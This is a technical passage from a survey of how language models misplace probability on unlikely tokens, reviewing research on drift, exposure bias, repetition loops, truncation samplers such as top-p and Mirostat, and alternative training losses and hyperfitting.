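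The same model looked well calibrated by the usual measure, with an average gap of only 0.02 between its confidence in its most likely word and how often that word appeared in the original passage. Its distributions for individual contexts were much less accurate, especially where people gave varied answers. Ilia and Aziz had to replace about 60% of these distributions with human ones before the distances between model and human answers resembled those between the two human groups. Sharpening the distributions by lowering the temperature to 0.5 did little to bring them closer to people's answers, reducing the average distance only to 0.61.

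A larger study looks more like evidence that models overestimate the tail. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared Pythia models' predictions with at least 100 human next-word answers to each of 3,085 sentence openings. The best-fitting model, which has 2.8 billion parameters, gave an average probability of only about 0.25 to words that three out of four people supplied. It spread the remaining probability over other words more evenly than people's answers were spread. Larger models matched the human answers better, but all of them had this fault.

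However, cloze answers cannot show that models give the tail more probability than writers do, because people may choose more obvious words when guessing than when writing. In Ilia and Aziz's data, the share of people who gave the most popular answer was a worse guide to the word in the original passage than GPT-2's confidence was. Its average error was 0.14, compared with 0.02 for GPT-2. The Pythia models that seemed too uncertain on the cloze task had nearly the right confidence on recent web text.

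### Languages with known probabilities

Artificial languages solve this problem because the researcher knows the true probability of every sentence. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, trained a GPT-2 Medium network on 1.5 million sentences of web text and treated its output at a temperature of 0.85 as the artificial language. They then trained new models on samples of this language and compared the new models' sentence probabilities with the true ones.

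The error on a sentence $x$ is $\log P_M(x)-\log P_L(x)$, where $P_L$ is the language's distribution and $P_M$ is that of the model that learned it. The models underestimated the probability of most sentences they had not seen in training. Any imperfect model underestimates sentences drawn from the language on average, because its average error on them is minus the forward KL divergence. It is more informative that the underestimation grew as sentences became rarer, and that the models did not make up for it by overestimating the most common sentences. More training data helped at first, but the improvement had nearly stopped by 30 million sentences.

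To find out where the missing probability went, LeBrun and colleagues damaged 500,000 test sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, up to 30 times each. The model they tested underestimated the probability of intact sentences, was about right on those with a few changes, and overestimated badly damaged sentences and random strings of tokens. It could therefore misplace probability even between sentences that were equally rare in the language, giving too little to an intact sentence and too much to a damaged one.

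The experiment shows the direction of the error better than its size. A damaged sentence may have a true probability so small that a model could overestimate it a billionfold and still almost never produce it. LeBrun and colleagues do not report the total probability of the damaged sentences, so their results can't be used to estimate how often ancestral sampling would produce one. A sentence can also be rare without containing any tail tokens, because a long series of fairly likely words is improbable as a whole.

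Another limitation is that a model generated the language. LeBrun and colleagues expected this to make learning easier, because most of the learners had the same design as the network that produced the text. If so, models of real language should do worse. But the researchers acknowledge that the language probably has less structure than a natural one, which may affect the results. Its sentences also don't always make sense. In one sample, a woman has a husband named Elizabeth, and a learner that matched the language perfectly would reproduce such mistakes.

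LeBrun and colleagues found that the learners did better when the language's temperature was raised and worse when it was lowered, and concluded that models tend to spread probability too uniformly. Zucchet and colleagues found that models give more probability to impossible words when more words could come next. The two findings seem to conflict, but the studies varied different properties of the language. Lowering the temperature makes bad words rarer without making them impossible, so the learner has to give them even lower probabilities. Zucchet and colleagues instead compared contexts in which different numbers of words were possible.

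Their artificial text came from word counts, so the leak occurs even when no neural network generated the language. The leak is also compatible with good calibration. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that models trained on context-free grammars, which generate sentences from explicit rules, had confidence that matched their accuracy. That measurement averages over many contexts, so it could miss a small leak.

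Tests on human text cannot detect drift, because the model always sees human-written context. The damaged sentences do contain mistakes, but the error on each sentence depends on the probabilities of both the mistake and all the words after it, so it does not separate misplacement from drift. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) reports that the entropy of models with up to 72 billion parameters starts close to their loss on human text, then rises as they continue their own output. A model can therefore be well calibrated after a human-written opening and still become too uncertain a few hundred tokens later.

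## Experiments on the sampler and on the words that follow a mistake

To measure drift, researchers have to let a model continue from its own words or from planted errors. If one bad word leads to others, truncation protects the text that follows as well as removing the bad word itself. When one token in a thousand is garbage, 18% of 200-token texts contain at least one garbage token, and the damage depends on whether the rest of each text stays coherent.

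### A model that cannot recover

Hewitt and colleagues illustrated the worst case with a 5-gram model trained on 10,000 documents. The model predicts each token by counting what followed the previous four tokens in those documents. Without smoothing, its samples made sense over short stretches, although one moved from a drone's sensors to people who "lived to sing another day". Hewitt and colleagues then smoothed the model by mixing in a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. One sample from the smoothed model began as a description of a medical disorder and turned mid-sentence into a string of unrelated words and fragments.

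The collapse happens because the uniform smoothing distribution sometimes supplies a token that never followed the previous four in training. The next context then contains a sequence that is not in the training text, so the model has no counts for it and draws the next token from the uniform distribution too. This produces another unseen context, and the cycle continues unless the model generates a sequence from the training text by chance.

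Nearly every long context is new to a neural network, but the network can still make sensible predictions in it. The 5-gram model therefore shows how one unlikely token could ruin a text, but not how often this happens in modern models.

### Rising entropy in long texts

Braverman, Chen and colleagues looked for drift in neural models in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019). They compared each model's perplexity on human text with the exponential of its average entropy while it generated long texts. The two numbers would be equal if the model matched the true distribution.

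| Model | Training text | Perplexity on human text | Exponential of entropy on its own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (an older type of network) | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| LSTM with a convolutional network | Billion-word corpus | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer | Billion-word corpus | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 |

All four models became more uncertain on their own text, and GPT-2 had the largest rise.

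Braverman and colleagues also give an example of how a tiny error can have this effect. Suppose a model writes texts of $T$ tokens and follows the true distribution, except that at each step it has a $1/T$ chance of switching permanently to random tokens. For 1,000-token texts, this adds about 1 nat to the total loss on a human text and raises perplexity by 0.1%. Yet about 37% of the tokens the model generates would be random. A model that had the same chance at each step of producing just one random token would have the same held-out perplexity, but only 0.1% of its tokens would be random.

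GPT-2's value of 61.2 in the last column indicates a partial loss of control rather than the permanent switch. A model choosing at random from its vocabulary would score 50,257.

Cao and colleagues measured how the gap between entropy and loss on human text changes with model size. They gave base models 128 tokens of human text as context and generated 5,000 samples of up to 1,024 tokens for each model and dataset. As models grew, the gap hardly shrank on Wikipedia articles and stories but shrank moderately on programming solutions.

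They explain the difference with a simplified model that derails whenever it generates a token that it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the token ranked $i$ is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of generating such a token after $m$ training examples is proportional to

$$m^{1/\alpha-1}$$

For the ordinary text in the study, $\alpha$ was close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data barely reduces the error, because new rare words keep appearing. For code, $\alpha$ was 1.5 and the exponent is −1/3. With that exponent, cutting the error tenfold would take about a thousand times as much data, compared with ten billion times as much for an exponent of −0.1. This could explain why developers truncate large models about as much as small ones. The measured exponents roughly matched the predictions, but the comparison covered only three datasets, and a match does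 not show that rare tokens cause the drift.

Truncation is not the only possible remedy. Braverman and colleagues tried a sampler that looks one step ahead:

$$P_\beta(v\mid x_{<t})\propto P(v\mid x_{<t})\,\exp\left(\beta H(v)\right)$$

Here $H(v)$ is the entropy of the model's next prediction if it chooses $v$ now. They fitted $\beta$ to minimise the loss on human text. Setting $\beta=0$ gives the original model, so the best $\beta$ cannot increase that loss. On an LSTM, the method lowered the perplexity of long generated texts by almost 20 points. It scores a word by the uncertainty that follows it, while truncation uses only the word's probability. The disadvantage is that it requires a further prediction for every candidate. Cao and colleagues prove that a version that uses the entropy of the whole continuation can remove the drift without increasing the loss, but they call it impractical.

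### Whether errors accumulate

Rising entropy shows that a model's predictions change as it writes, but not that they get worse. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) measured the errors more directly. Exposure bias is the mismatch between training, in which a model always sees human-written context, and generation, in which it sees its own output.

Arora and colleagues gave the smallest GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and let it continue each one up to a length of 512 tokens. They used a GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia as a stand-in for the true distribution, and measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at each position. The excess error is the percentage by which the total divergence on generated text exceeds what it would be if the divergence per token were the same as on human text.

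| Decoding method | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 70% | 0.81 |
| Greedy decoding | 61% | 0.90 |
| Top-p, p = 0.94 | 49% | 0.22 |
| Ancestral sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 35% | 0.17 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |

Errors accumulated with every method. Log perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error on human contexts but only 0.40 with the average error on generated ones, so it did not reflect most of the accumulation.

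Arora and colleagues describe total error as growing nearly quadratically, which is the worst case in theory. But over 512 tokens, that worst case would multiply the total by 512, while ancestral sampling multiplied it by only 1.39.

The table also fits poorly with the idea that truncation works by preventing errors from accumulating. Top-p had more excess error than ancestral sampling, top-k had slightly less, and a temperature above 1, which makes unlikely words more common, had the least. Among the four sampling methods, excess error rose with the amount of repetition, so the test may mainly detect loops. It may also miss nonsense, because both models could make similarly vague predictions after a meaningless passage, and the divergence between them would then be small.

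He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, later renamed *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia and gave it a 20-word prompt followed by 20 to 60 more words, taken either from the human article or from the model's own output under ancestral sampling. The model then wrote another 20 words. If errors accumulated, the model should have continued human text clearly better than its own, and the gap should have grown with the length of the passage.

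Continuations of human text scored about 1% or less above continuations of the model's own text on automatic metrics, most of which measure overlap with human text, and this advantage did not grow. Human raters also saw little difference. After 60 words, they rated the quality of continuations of human text 3.61 out of 5, compared with 3.59 for continuations of the model's own text. The scores for consistency with the context were 3.93 and 3.80, but the model's own passages were harder to continue consistently because they were worse to begin with.

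He and colleagues then replaced 30% of the words in the human passages with random ones, which lowered the scores by about 10%. Shuffling the words lowered them by 6 to 10%, but this effect faded as the model wrote more text after the shuffled passage. The researchers call this self-recovery and suggest that it prevents errors from building up.

These results rule out the behaviour of the 5-gram model, but they are weaker evidence about rare mistakes. If one word in a thousand were garbage, only about 6% of 60-word passages would contain one. Even if such a word made the next 20 words a sixth worse, the average score would fall by only 1%. Overlap scores also reward ordinary phrases, so they can stay high when a text returns to fluent sentences but has lost its subject.

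Differences in passage length also explain some of the disagreement. He and colleagues tested passages of up to about 100 words, while Arora and colleagues generated 512 tokens and Cao and colleagues up to 1,024. A model could return to grammatical text within a few dozen words and still drift over several hundred. The evidence fits this combination better than permanent derailment or full recovery.

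### Planting words in current models

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested 19 open instruction-tuned models of about 2 to 72 billion parameters on simple factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the" in its answer, a program replaced it with an unrelated word such as "canoe", and the model continued from the altered text. Each model was tested on 100 questions with 101 replacements, for a total of 10,100 trials per model.

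Three of the 19 models also judged all the answers, by majority vote. Depending on the model, 62 to 97% of the altered answers became incoherent, repeated themselves or kept returning to the odd word, but 12 to 48% still gave the correct answer. Some answers had one of these faults and were still correct. One model, asked for the capital of Australia, wrote "Canoeberra" and then corrected itself to "Canberra".

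Over the eight tokens after each replacement, the average surprise of the models' tokens was 0.06 to 0.54 nats higher than in a normal answer, which multiplies perplexity by 1.06 to 1.7. An answer can therefore be seriously damaged while uncertainty rises only modestly.

The experiment is harsher than ordinary sampling because most answers contain "the" more than once and the program replaced it each time, even when a model was trying to correct the error. It shows that current models do not reliably recover from repeated interference, but it does not measure the effect of a single mistake.

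Inserting a word into a conversation can also make a model repeat it. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) studied models that listen and speak at the same time. The researchers inserted "purple" into conversations where it had not occurred and counted how often the model said it in the next 20 seconds. More insertions led to more repetitions in both models tested.

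### Repetition loops

Repetition is the opposite problem from rising entropy, because a loop makes the text more predictable. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied how repetition develops in a 750-million-parameter transformer. They repeated a sentence up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability the model assigned to each token.

More than 90% of the tokens were more probable on their second appearance than on their first. Their probabilities kept rising with almost every further repetition until they levelled off. This happened even with strings of random words, but the probabilities rose faster and further for sentences that were probable from the start. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learns, as a shortcut, to copy what followed a phrase when it appeared before.

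The result explains why greedy decoding, which writes probable sentences and always takes the most probable next token, is so prone to loops. According to Xu and colleagues, sampling helps because it produces less probable sentences, which reinforce themselves less, and because it can leave a loop by chance.

Larger models have the same tendency. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found it in OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters. Ten repetitions greatly raised a sentence's probability, and even a single repeated token could start the process. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) cites evidence that models, especially small ones, also repeat themselves when their predictions are uncertain. An unlikely word could therefore lead to a loop as well as to nonsense.

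Truncation can make a loop permanent. Suppose the token that continues a loop has a probability of 0.96 at every step. Ancestral sampling has an 87% chance of choosing a different token at least once within 50 steps. Top-p with $p=0.95$ keeps only the repeating token, so the text can never leave the loop. Hewitt and colleagues saw this with a prompt that repeated "The feeling!" several times. Top-p allowed only another repetition, while epsilon and eta sampling allowed alternatives.

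### Controlling the surprise of a text

In *Mirostat*, Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) observed both failures in the smallest GPT-2. They generated ten 900-token texts from one prompt at each of several settings. With a small $k$ or $p$, average surprise fell as the text grew longer and repetition increased, which they call the boredom trap. With a large $k$ or $p$, surprise rose and the text became incoherent, which they call the confusion trap. At moderate settings, surprise levelled off, as it did in the human-written continuation.

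This explains why moderate truncation works best in long texts. Each failure makes more failures of the same kind likely, so a setting that is slightly too strict or too loose may do little harm in a short passage but much more in a long one.

Mirostat, the sampler they designed, corrects the setting as it writes. The user chooses a target for the average surprise in bits (negative logarithms to base 2). Before each token, the program estimates how steeply probability falls with rank, expressed as an exponent $s$, and applies top-k with

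$$k=\left(\frac{(s-1)\,2^{\mu}}{1-N^{-(s-1)}}\right)^{1/s}$$

where $N$ is the size of the vocabulary. The control value $\mu$ starts at twice the target. If the chosen token is more surprising than the target, the program lowers $\mu$, and if it is less surprising, the program raises it. With a target of 3 bits, $s=1.1$ and a vocabulary of 50,000, $k$ starts at about 8. If predictable text pushes $\mu$ up from 6 to 8, $k$ rises to about 28, which gives the model more ways out of a loop.

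Mirostat kept the surprise close to the target throughout the 900 tokens. Basu and colleagues also found that, for a given model, the amount of repetition depended on the average surprise and hardly at all on whether they used top-k, top-p or Mirostat. Repetition of longer phrases almost disappeared above 3 bits.

In a test with 43 participants, 300-token texts with an average surprise of 3 bits got the best ratings for fluency, coherence and quality, ahead of texts at 2.5, 4 and 5 bits. Three bits correspond to a perplexity of 8, close to the perplexity of about 7 at which ratings peaked in the likelihood-trap experiment. Texts from top-p with the same average surprise got similar ratings, so readers seemed to care more about the level of surprise than the method that produced it. All the texts continued a single prompt, so the best level may differ for other prompts.

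### Which features of truncation matter

In *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation*, Nadeem, Cho and colleagues (2020) directly tested which parts of a sampling rule are necessary. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on news and generated texts of 40 to 50 tokens at many sampler settings. They measured quality by overlap with human text and by ratings from 25 crowdworkers per text. At equal diversity, top-k, top-p and temperature sampling scored equally well on quality.

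Nadeem and colleagues identified three properties that these methods share:

- **Entropy reduction:** the altered distribution always has lower entropy than the original.
- **Order preservation:** a token never overtakes one that was more probable.
- **Slope preservation:** among the kept tokens, the gaps between log-probabilities keep the same proportions to one another.

For three kept tokens $i$, $j$ and $k$, in order of probability, the last property means that this ratio does not change:

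$$\frac{\log P(i)-\log P(j)}{\log P(j)-\log P(k)}$$

They then built samplers that each broke one property.

To violate entropy reduction, they adjusted the temperature at every step until the distribution had a fixed entropy. This made the model uncertain even where only one word fitted, and the text lost basic sentence structure. A version that could only lower the entropy worked as well as the standard methods. Mirostat also targets a constant level of surprise, but it does so on average over the text and never flattens a distribution. The failure of the fixed-entropy sampler is evidence against the idea that every word should carry the same amount of information.

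To break slope preservation, they mixed random noise into the probabilities of the tokens that top-k had kept. Even a small amount reduced quality. In one of their examples the noise had a weight of 0.5%, enough to affect about one in five 50-token texts. A small amount of misplaced probability can therefore do visible harm even when it all falls on tokens that top-k kept.

Preserving the order of the tokens' probabilities turned out to be unnecessary. Nadeem and colleagues tried a sampler that always kept the most probable token and removed each of the others with a fixed probability, regardless of rank. It performed as well as top-k and top-p, and human ratings confirmed the result. Quality fell sharply when the sampler could also remove the most probable token.

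This is surprising if truncation works by removing the tail, since random removal does not target the tail. With a 75% chance of removal, the leading token of the seven-token toy distribution rises from 0.50 to about 0.83 on average. The second token falls from 0.25 to about 0.08 and the last from 0.01 to about 0.004, so the last keeps a larger share of its original probability than the second. Moving probability to the leading token seems to be enough to improve short texts, even when some of the tail remains at every step.

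### Whether the zeros matter

Temperature never removes a token, so its success here again suggests that making bad tokens rare works as well as removing them.

Temperature and top-p sampling can reduce entropy by similar amounts but have very different effects on perplexity. On the toy distribution, a temperature of 0.7 reduces entropy to 1.06, while top-p with $p=0.9$ reduces it to 1.13. If the toy distribution is the true one, temperature raises held-out perplexity only from 3.9 to 4.2, while top-p makes it infinite because it assigns zero probability to tokens that can occur. These exact zeros contribute little to the quality of the text.

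Hewitt and colleagues state that truncation has proved more useful than temperature, citing Holtzman and colleagues among their evidence. Nucleus sampling had the higher HUSE score in that study, but the temperature setting produced more predictable text than people write, so the difference in scores could come from either the method or the strictness of the setting. When Zhang and colleagues compared methods at equal entropy, nucleus sampling did better only when entropy was low. For open-ended text at moderate settings, the evidence that truncation is better than temperature is weak.

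## Training experiments that replace the perplexity objective

Cross-entropy penalises a model far more for giving too little probability to a word that fits than for giving some to a word that doesn't. A different training loss might therefore produce a model that needs no truncation. Four groups tested this between 2020 and 2023 by changing the loss. A fifth group kept the loss but trained each model until it had almost memorised a small set of texts, which made its perplexity much worse but improved its writing.

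### Learning the zeros during training

Truncation adds zeros to a model that never produced any in training. Martins and colleagues instead trained GPT-2 Medium to produce its own. They replaced the softmax with entmax, which chooses the distribution $Q$ that maximises

$$\sum_v Q(v)\,z_v+\frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\sum_v\left(Q(v)-Q(v)^\alpha\right)$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the second term is a generalised entropy. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 the result becomes the softmax, and at $\alpha=2$ it is sparsemax. For three tokens with logits of 3, 2 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, while entmax with $\alpha=1.5$ gives 0.83, 0.17 and 0.

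Entmax has its own loss, which stays finite when the observed token has zero probability. If the third token came next in this example, the loss would be 3.06, while cross-entropy would be infinite. As with cross-entropy, the gradient is each token's predicted probability, minus 1 for the token that came next. The average gradient is zero only when the model's distribution equals the true one. The loss therefore does not favor underestimating the probability of rare words, but entmax can assign tokens zero probability, which softmax cannot.

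Held-out perplexity can still be infinite, but the sparse model did about as well as the ordinary softmax model on smoothed perplexity. It scored 13.23 on the larger of two Wikipedia datasets, compared with 13.29 for softmax and 15.51 for nucleus sampling. It did slightly better than softmax on books (10.70 versus 10.80) and worse on the smaller Wikipedia dataset (13.91 versus 12.74). It also kept more tokens than nucleus sampling, an average of 2,532 compared with 562.

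Five crowdworkers rated each method's completions of 100 stories from 1 to 5. Sampling directly from the sparse entmax model scored 3.6 for engagement, compared with 3.2 for nucleus sampling and 2.9 for top-k, and it tied with nucleus sampling on fluency. Volunteers who chatted with dialogue versions of the models also found entmax more engaging, by 3.9 to 3.3. Martins and colleagues left ordinary ancestral sampling out of both comparisons because earlier work had found that it produced poor text. The ratings show that a model trained to give some tokens zero probability can do without a separate truncation rule, but they don't show how much this training improved on ordinary ancestral sampling.

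Martins and colleagues credit the improvement to using the same distribution in training and generation. Smoothed perplexity rose to 20.69 when they applied entmax to the model trained with the ordinary loss, and to 43.19 when they applied nucleus sampling to the model trained with entmax. But there is no reason to expect logits fitted to one output function to suit another, so this test does not show that the mismatch harms ordinary truncated models.

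### Dropping the hardest examples

Kang and Hashimoto blamed the training data as much as the loss. In the headline dataset they checked by hand, headlines with unsupported facts had an average log loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others. Over 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 contained unsupported facts. A high loss thus suggests a bad example, and cross-entropy gives these examples the most influence.

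Their method, loss truncation, first trains a model in the ordinary way so that its losses become informative. It then continues training but skips every example whose loss is in the highest share $c$ of recent losses. The justification is a bound on total variation distance, in which $P_c$ is the data distribution after removing that share:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P^*,Q)^2\le\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P_c\,\|\,Q)+2c+c^2$$

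Unlike Pinsker's inequality, this bound can stay finite when the model cannot produce some human texts. However, the experiments used $c=0.6$, for which the last two terms add up to 1.56. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at that setting. Even at $c=0.4$, the two terms would add up to 0.96.

Kang and Hashimoto trained an LSTM to write headlines and measured the quality and diversity components of HUSE separately:

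| Training and sampling | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, ancestral sampling | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary loss, top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary loss, top-k, k = 100 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Loss truncation, ancestral sampling | 0.70 | 0.88 |

Ancestral samples from the model retrained with loss truncation were about as good as truncated samples from the ordinary model, and more diverse. The gap in diversity may be exaggerated because HUSE heavily penalises a sampler that gives human text zero probability. In one example, for an article about floods in southern Africa, ancestral sampling from the ordinary model produced a headline about an earthquake, while the retrained model produced one about floods.

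Restricting the output still helped after training with the new loss. Stricter top-p sampling from the retrained model produced headlines that overlapped more with the human ones. Kang and Hashimoto got the best factual accuracy by generating many headlines and choosing at random from the most probable tenth. Crowdworkers rated these headlines 3.79 for accuracy, compared with 3.63 for human headlines and 2.96 for the ordinary model's ancestral samples. The paper does not report held-out perplexity, which would probably rise because the new loss ignores the examples that contribute most to it.

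Loss truncation worked badly on longer texts. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, applied it to stories and got a MAUVE score of 0.45, compared with 0.56 for ordinary training. A long story has a high total loss even if every sentence is good, so the method dropped many long stories. As a result, the model's own stories shrank from an average of 511 tokens to 384.

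### Giving surprising words less weight

Ji and colleagues avoided this problem by working on single tokens. Their loss, TaiLr, multiplies the log loss on each human token by a weight that depends on the probability $q$ the model gives it:

$$w=\frac{q}{\gamma+(1-\gamma)\,q}$$

With $\gamma=0.00001$, which worked best for stories, a token with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 0.999, and one with a probability of 0.00001 has a weight of 0.5. A lower limit, 0.2 in this case, keeps the weight from vanishing early in training.

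Ji and colleagues derived the formula from total variation distance. Since the true distribution is unknown, they substituted the observed token for it. A single token is a noisy estimate of a distribution that allows many tokens, so they mixed it with the model's own prediction, which reduces the noise but adds some bias. The setting $\gamma$ is the weight on the observed token. At $\gamma=0$ the loss is ordinary cross-entropy.

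Training treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. Without the lower limit, each step is then the same as a step on the loss

$$-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\left(\gamma+(1-\gamma)\,q\right)$$

This is a log loss with a floor under the probability, much like smoothed perplexity, so it is finite at $q=0$. A perfectly flexible model would minimise it by giving no probability to tokens whose true probability is below roughly $\gamma$. With the lower limit of 0.2, the model would give these tokens about a fifth of their true probability. TaiLr therefore trains a model to give unlikely tokens less probability, even if its probabilities for them were already accurate.

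Ji and colleagues tested ancestral sampling on artificial languages generated by other models. With 10,000 training texts from a small LSTM, TaiLr lowered the perplexity of generated text under the source model from 31.6 to 26.9 and made the samples more varied. Held-out perplexity hardly changed, falling from 22.6 to 22.4. The excess error that builds up as a model continues its own text, measured over 15 tokens, fell from 40.1% to 8.6%. With 400,000 texts from GPT-2 Medium, the perplexity of generated text fell only from 138.4 to 137.6, while held-out perplexity fell from 260 to 253.

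TaiLr barely improved the samples on the harder language, which is closer to real text. On real stories it raised MAUVE from 0.56 to 0.65, but every method in that comparison used nucleus sampling with $p=0.95$. The result shows that TaiLr can improve truncated text, but it doesn't show that TaiLr makes truncation unnecessary.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MixCE*, asked directly whether a better loss could replace the sampling rules. Their objective mixes the two directions of cross-entropy, with $\eta$ as the weight on the ordinary one:

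$$-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P^*}\left[\log Q(x)\right]-(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\log P^*(x)\right]$$

The second term requires the true probability of the model's own text, which is unknown. Zhang and colleagues replaced the logarithm of that probability with the probability itself, which lets the term be rewritten as an average over available human text. They also replaced the probability of the whole text with separate token probabilities, which they describe as a rough approximation. The result is ordinary training with each token weighted by $\eta+(1-\eta)q$, which takes no more computation.

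The MixCE paper fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-2 on three kinds of English text. Ancestral samples from the MixCE models had higher MAUVE scores than those from ordinary models, their diversity was closer to that of human text, and people preferred them. However, ordinary models with a carefully tuned top-p produced text similar to that of the MixCE models. The MixCE models worked best with $p$ closer to 1, so they needed less truncation, as one would expect if the loss were partly responsible for the bad tail.

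Another possible explanation is that samples from a MixCE model are better only because training does some of the sharpening that the sampler would otherwise do. MixCE would sharpen even a perfect model, because its second term becomes the average probability that the model gives to the observed token. That average is highest when all the probability is on the most likely token, as in greedy decoding. If the seven-token toy distribution is the true one and $\eta=0.5$, the best solution raises the leading token's probability from 0.50 to 0.58, lowers the last token's from 0.010 to 0.007, and increases held-out perplexity by about 1.4%.

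Training needs both forward and reverse cross-entropy, because a model trained only on reverse cross-entropy would eventually write just the most likely text for each prompt. In the story test of Ji and colleagues, GOLD, an earlier method that approximates reverse cross-entropy, scored only 0.15 on MAUVE and produced far more repetitive text than the other methods.

None of these four studies trained a language model larger than GPT-2. Researchers have continued to alter the loss, and in 2025 Verine and colleagues did so to raise recall. But new losses have not displaced nucleus sampling, which was still the default in deployed conversational systems in 2026.

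### Overfitting that improves the text

A newer line of work keeps cross-entropy but trains for much longer than usual on very little text. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) further trained pretrained models on 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long. They repeated the passages 20 times at a low learning rate, until the training loss was close to zero. Developers normally stop far earlier because this much repetition makes a model worse at predicting new text.

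The researchers then gave each model the first 32 tokens of 300 human texts, 100 each from Wikipedia, fiction and news. Freelance raters compared each continuation with the original. The table shows how often they judged the model's text at least as good as the original for passages of 256 tokens, including the opening. The perplexities are for the 32-token openings and are high partly because the models had little context.

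| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Greedy, before | Truncated sampling, before | Greedy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 245 | 467 | 4.9% | 21.1% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 34 | 545 | 17.1% | 35.6% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 36 | 389 | 25.6% | 38.5% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 29 | 255 | 34.4% | – | 52.4% |

Perplexity on these openings rose by a factor of about 9 to 16 for the three larger models, yet readers liked the greedy text much better. Both greedy columns used the same sampling rule, so the result shows more clearly than any experiment with truncation that quality can improve while perplexity worsens.

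Hyperfitting's advantage over truncated sampling is less certain. In passages of 128 tokens, truncated sampling from the original DeepSeek and 8-billion-parameter Llama models did as well as greedy decoding after hyperfitting. The truncation settings were strict, combining $p=0.9$ and $k=50$ with a temperature of 0.7. Strict settings tend to cause repetition in long texts, so looser settings might have narrowed the gap at 256 tokens.

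Hyperfitting worsens perplexity mainly by making a model overconfident. On the full human texts, the average probability of Llama 8B's most likely token rose from 48% to 74%, and perplexity rose from 13.1 to 103. In one news text that mentions Manchester City, the original model gave "United" 42% and "City" 21% after "Manchester". The hyperfitted model gave "United" 93% and "City" 2%, which raised the loss on "City" from 1.6 to 3.9. A reader of generated text would accept either word as a good continuation.

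Carlsson and colleagues checked whether the models were reciting memorised fiction. Fewer than 2% of the generated texts shared more than ten consecutive tokens with the training fiction. Blocking longer copied sequences lowered the ratings only slightly, from 42.9% to 41.2% for Llama 8B. The subject of the training text also mattered less than one might expect, since a version of Llama 8B hyperfitted on news got better ratings on fiction (59.3%) than one hyperfitted on fiction (41.0%).

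The process is partly arbitrary. Training on the same 2,000 passages in a different order produced a model with a different most likely token in about 30% of contexts. The process also caused some loss of knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Llama 8B's score fell from 65.4% to 58.9%, while DeepSeek's fell by about two points.

Carlsson and colleagues used only greedy decoding on the hyperfitted models, so their results don't show whether a model can do without truncation. Greedy decoding is the strictest form of truncation because it keeps only one token. They suggest that ancestral sampling might be nearly deterministic because the distributions are so sharp. But the top token's average probability was 74% in human-written contexts, so ancestral sampling would choose a different token there about a quarter of the time. We don't know whether those tokens would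 be any good.

### How hyperfitting reorders the candidates

Carlsson and colleagues propose that very low training loss teaches a model to rank good words first, which ordinary training does little to encourage.

Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *Beyond Temperature* and examined the token ranking. They first tested whether hyperfitting was equivalent to lowering the temperature. At a temperature of 0.59, the original TinyLlama had the same average entropy as the hyperfitted model, but 60% of its two-token sequences were repeats, compared with 14% after hyperfitting. This was almost inevitable, because temperature never changes which token ranks first and so cannot change greedy text.

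Of the tokens that hyperfitted TinyLlama generated, 61% had ranked first in the original model's predictions, 26% had ranked second to tenth, and 13% had ranked lower, some of them below 200th. Top-k sampling with $k=10$ on the original model would have excluded that last 13%. The original model's tail therefore contained many words that worked well in context, but a truncation rule could not distinguish them from the bad ones because their probabilities were also low.

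Li and colleagues also tested whether hyperfitting simply makes certain tokens more likely regardless of context. They took the 500 tokens that had risen most in rank and raised their logits in the original model by a fixed amount. This increased repetition, severely when the boost was large, so the reordering must depend on context. Most of the change occurred near the end of the network. Training small add-on weights in only the last five layers reduced TinyLlama's repeated pairs from 59% to 35%, a smaller reduction than full hyperfitting achieved.

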